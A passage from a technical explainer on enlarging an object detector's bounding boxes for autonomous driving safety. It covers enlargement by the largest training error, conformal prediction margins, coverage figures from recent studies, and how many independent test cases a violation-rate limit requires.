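The proof applies only to upright rectangles, so it does not cover PIXOR's rotated boxes, and it requires every object to have a predicted box with the stated IoU. Schuster and colleagues' formula does not assume that new data resemble the training data, and they contrast it with methods that do. However, the car cannot measure the IoU while driving, so the claim that it never falls below 0.5 has to come from data.

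A planner buffer reduces the enlargement factor only slightly for large vehicles. The largest car that Schuster and colleagues consider is 7 metres long and 2.5 metres wide, and can appear up to 7.43 metres wide at an angle, so a buffer of 50 centimetres on each side lowers the factor for an IoU of 0.5 only from 3 to 2.87. If the IoU is always at least 0.9, a buffer of about 82 centimetres is enough without any enlargement.

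### Enlarging by the largest error in the data

The measured factors in the table come from an earlier method. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, proposed measuring how much each predicted box needs to grow on the training images, then applying the largest factor in each dimension to every box predicted on the road. In their illustration, the boxes for three pedestrians need width factors of 1.9, 1.8 and 1.0 and height factors of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.0, so the system would make every later box 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as high. Non-max inclusion also enlarges boxes, but by an amount that depends on the neighbouring predictions in the same scan.

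Cheng and colleagues wrote the safety argument in formal logic and checked it with a theorem prover. They first assumed that the training data faithfully represent the road and that the enlarged boxes cover every label in the training data. These two premises were not enough to prove that the boxes also cover every pedestrian on the road. The researchers also had to assume that each label contains the whole pedestrian, and that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C.

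They acknowledge that the first premise is extremely strong. Formally, it is that whatever holds for the detector on all training images also holds on the road. This would imply that a detector with zero training loss also has zero loss on the road. If the premise is false, the method can fail most badly for a detector that has memorised its training boxes, because its predicted boxes need no enlarging on the training images and so are not enlarged on the road.

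Measuring the growth on held-out images avoids this problem and gives an upper limit on the probability that a new object needs more. If 99 held-out objects and one new object come from the same conditions, each is equally likely to need the most growth, so the new object needs more than all the others with a probability of at most 1 per cent.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction generalises this reasoning from the largest error to any chosen rank. For n held-out objects and a desired coverage c, an engineer sorts the n errors from smallest to largest and takes the one with rank

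k = (n + 1) · c, rounded up

Every new box then grows by that error.

Suppose nine held-out cars extend beyond their predicted boxes by 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 15 pixels, measured on the worst side of each. For 80 per cent coverage, the rank k is (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth error is 7 pixels, so the system moves all four sides of every new box outward by 7 pixels. Coverage of 90 per cent requires the ninth error, 15 pixels. For 95 per cent, k rounds up to 10, but there are only nine errors, so at least 19 cars are needed.

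The enlarged box is guaranteed to contain the new object's labelled box with a probability of at least c, provided that the held-out objects and the new one are exchangeable. This means that any order of them is equally likely, as with independent draws from the same conditions. The probability is an average over all possible held-out sets and new objects. Andéol and colleagues stress that the guarantee may not hold for each held-out set or each new image. Overall coverage of 90 per cent could therefore include 99 per cent coverage for cars in full view and 50 per cent for half-hidden ones.

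With few held-out objects, the true coverage depends heavily on chance. In the example with nine cars and a target of 80 per cent, about 7 per cent of possible held-out sets would give a margin with true coverage below 60 per cent. With 1,000 objects and a target of 90 per cent, the true coverage usually lies between 88 and 92 per cent. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction*, a 2026 paper on robot navigation, describes a remedy, which is to aim for higher coverage than desired so that the desired coverage holds for, say, 95 per cent of held-out sets.

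An engineer also has to choose between a fixed margin and one proportional to the size of the box. A fixed margin of seven pixels on each side widens a 20-pixel box by 70 per cent but a 200-pixel box by only 7 per cent, whereas a proportional margin widens both by the same percentage. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies both kinds to runways seen from landing aircraft. The system crops the image to the predicted box, then detects the runway's corners to estimate the aircraft's position. This estimate becomes unreliable if fewer than three corners are visible, and a box with a high IoU can still leave corners out.

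The margin can also differ for each side of the box. *TriCCOT* (2026), a paper on detecting objects in space, calculates a separate correction for each edge, which can move the edge inwards or outwards. If a detector places all its boxes 5 pixels too far left, this method moves them back, whereas a symmetrical margin would add 5 unnecessary pixels on the left.

### Coverage and box growth in recent tests

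Separate corrections for the four sides make the guarantee for the whole box weaker. If each side may be wrong in 10 per cent of cases, at least one side may be wrong in up to 40 per cent, which leaves a promise of only 60 per cent. Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, tested this setting on three driving datasets. They compared a fixed margin with one that grows with the detector's own estimate of its uncertainty:

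| Dataset | Fixed margin: coverage | Fixed margin: IoU | Scaled margin: coverage | Scaled margin: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 75% | 75.0% | 72% | 80.4% |
| BDD | 74% | 43.2% | 72% | 46.2% |
| CODA | 72% | 44.8% | 70% | 50.6% |

Coverage exceeded the guaranteed 60 per cent because errors on different sides of a box tend to occur together. But at least a quarter of the enlarged boxes still failed to contain the object. Enlarging a box also makes it take in more area outside the object. An enlarged box that contains the whole label and has an IoU of 43 per cent has about 2.3 times the label's area.

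Scaling the margin increased the IoU, partly because the boxes with scaled margins covered slightly fewer objects. Another test on KITTI, in which the model also predicted the class, allows a fairer comparison. With an error of 5 per cent per side, the boxes covered 88 per cent of the objects with or without scaling, and the IoU was 70.2 per cent with scaling and 59.0 per cent without.

Andéol and colleagues control the class threshold as well as the box margin. On COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, they allowed an average of 5 per cent of the objects in an image to extend beyond their boxes. With the detector DETR and the best of many settings, the measured share was 4.9 per cent, and the boxes became 1.58 times as wide and high, with about 2.5 times the area. When they only required boxes to cover 95 per cent of each object's area on average, a factor of 1.06 was enough. This weaker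 requirement may still leave a cyclist's front wheel outside the box, which matters if the planner treats everything outside the box as free.

Their results for another detector, YOLOv8, are in doubt. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, reran four of the settings with the published code, and the boxes needed less enlargement each time. The difference was large in three of the four, for example a factor of 1.30 instead of 3.87. They suspect that the code misplaces boxes when it processes several images at once. When they processed eight images together in a smaller run, one factor rose from 1.24 to 4.70, close to the published 4.54.

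The measured error was near its target of 5 per cent in both the original and the repeated runs. Conformal prediction compensates for misplaced boxes by enlarging them more, so the guarantee still holds when a software fault misplaces them. Coverage alone will not reveal such a fault, so engineers also have to check how much the boxes grew.

### Changed conditions and missed objects

The guarantee no longer applies when conditions on the road differ from those in the held-out data. Taylor and colleagues kept a YOLOv8 detector unchanged and used held-out images to find the class threshold at which it misses an average of 20 per cent of the objects in an image. With a threshold set on clear-day images, the detector missed 28 to 36 per cent of objects at night. Separate thresholds for night images brought the average back to 20 per cent but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. The car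 also has to recognise the conditions to choose the right threshold.

Ries and colleagues' tests included CODA, a collection of unusual road situations, with a detector trained on other data. They apparently took the held-out errors from CODA too, in which case the guarantee still applied. The test therefore shows that conformal prediction works with a detector trained on other data, but it doesn't show that a margin calculated on one dataset will work on another.

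Many conformal methods calculate coverage only for objects the detector has found. In the tests by Taylor and colleagues, 11 to 18 per cent of objects had no matching box even when the detector reported every box scoring at least 0.001. No threshold can bring the missed share below that level. An engineer who reads "95 per cent coverage" therefore has to check whether missed objects count as failures.

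### How many test cases a tolerance needs

After fixing the detector, the margin and the tolerance, an engineer can use fresh held-out data to limit the violation rate. Suppose n independent cases contain no violation. If the true rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

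If a test of 3,000 cases contains no violations, the upper limit on the violation rate is 0.1 per cent, because at any higher rate more than 95 per cent of such tests would contain at least one. One violation in n cases raises the limit to about 4.7/n and two raise it to about 6.3/n, so supporting a limit of 0.1 per cent would take about 4,700 or 6,300 cases. The engineer has to set the number of cases in advance. Retraining on the violations and testing again on the same cases would make the result meaningless, because those cases would have become training data.

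This limit is stronger than the guarantee of conformal prediction, which holds only on average. If the margin is the largest error among 999 held-out objects, average coverage is at least 99.9 per cent, but about 37 per cent of such held-out sets give a margin whose true coverage is below that. To be 95 per cent confident that a particular margin reaches 99.9 per cent, an engineer again needs about 3,000 objects, because the same formula applies.

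A violation rate of 0.1 per cent may still be far too high, because a car that meets 1,000 vehicles a day would average one violation a day. A test needs 3 million cases without a violation to support a rate of one in a million.

Successive video frames are not independent cases. At ten frames per second, a camera records 3,000 frames in five minutes. If 40 vehicles pass one after another in that time, each appears in about 75 frames, from nearly the same angle and in the same light. A detector that places a vehicle correctly in one frame will probably do so in the next, so the later frames add little information. The engineer should count 40 cases and record a violation for a vehicle if the error exceeds the tolerance in any of its frames. If there are no violations, the upper limit on the violation rate is about 7 per cent of vehicles. All 40 vehicles were recorded on one road in one afternoon's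 weather, so the result does not support claims about rain or darkness.

The same correction applies to published figures. The path predictor of Avineri and colleagues had 59,095 samples, but they came from at most about 420 pedestrians. Even a perfect result could not have supported a limit below about 0.7 per cent per pedestrian, whereas dividing 3 by the number of samples would suggest 0.005 per cent.

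Dependence also matters when engineers split data. If neighbouring frames land in both the training set and the held-out set, the held-out errors will be too small. *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) keeps all objects from one image in the same part, and Taylor and colleagues keep near-duplicate frames together. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026), which predicts the movements of objects around a robot, splits its data by complete trajectories. Its guarantee is therefore an average over trajectories and does not hold for each scene.

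### Enlargement compared with a different loss

Enlargement needs no retraining and works with any detector, even one whose weights the engineer cannot change. It takes a set of held-out labels and a few additions per box. However, larger boxes reduce the free space available to the planner. If the factor of 1.58 from the COCO test applied to parked cars 1.8 metres wide, each box would extend 52 centimetres beyond the car on either side. A gap of 3.2 metres between two parked cars would shrink to about 2.2 metres. A car that is also 1.8 metres wide and keeps a buffer of 30 centimetres on each side needs 2.4 metres, so its planner would reject the gap even though the car and its buffer would fit.

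Training with a different loss can reduce the errors themselves, and therefore the margin, but it requires retraining, and its effect on new images is known only after a test. An engineer can combine the two methods by training with a tolerance loss first and then calculating the margin from held-out errors. If the planner buffer already covers Δ, the margin only has to cover the part of each error beyond Δ.

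Neither method helps when the trained detector misses an object on the road. A label-dependent loss can make such misses rarer by penalising them in training, but a missed object has no box to enlarge. If a detector finds 85 per cent of the vehicles and its enlarged boxes contain 95 per cent of those, the planner has a large enough box for only about 81 per cent of all vehicles. Enlarging the boxes further could not raise that share above 85 per cent.
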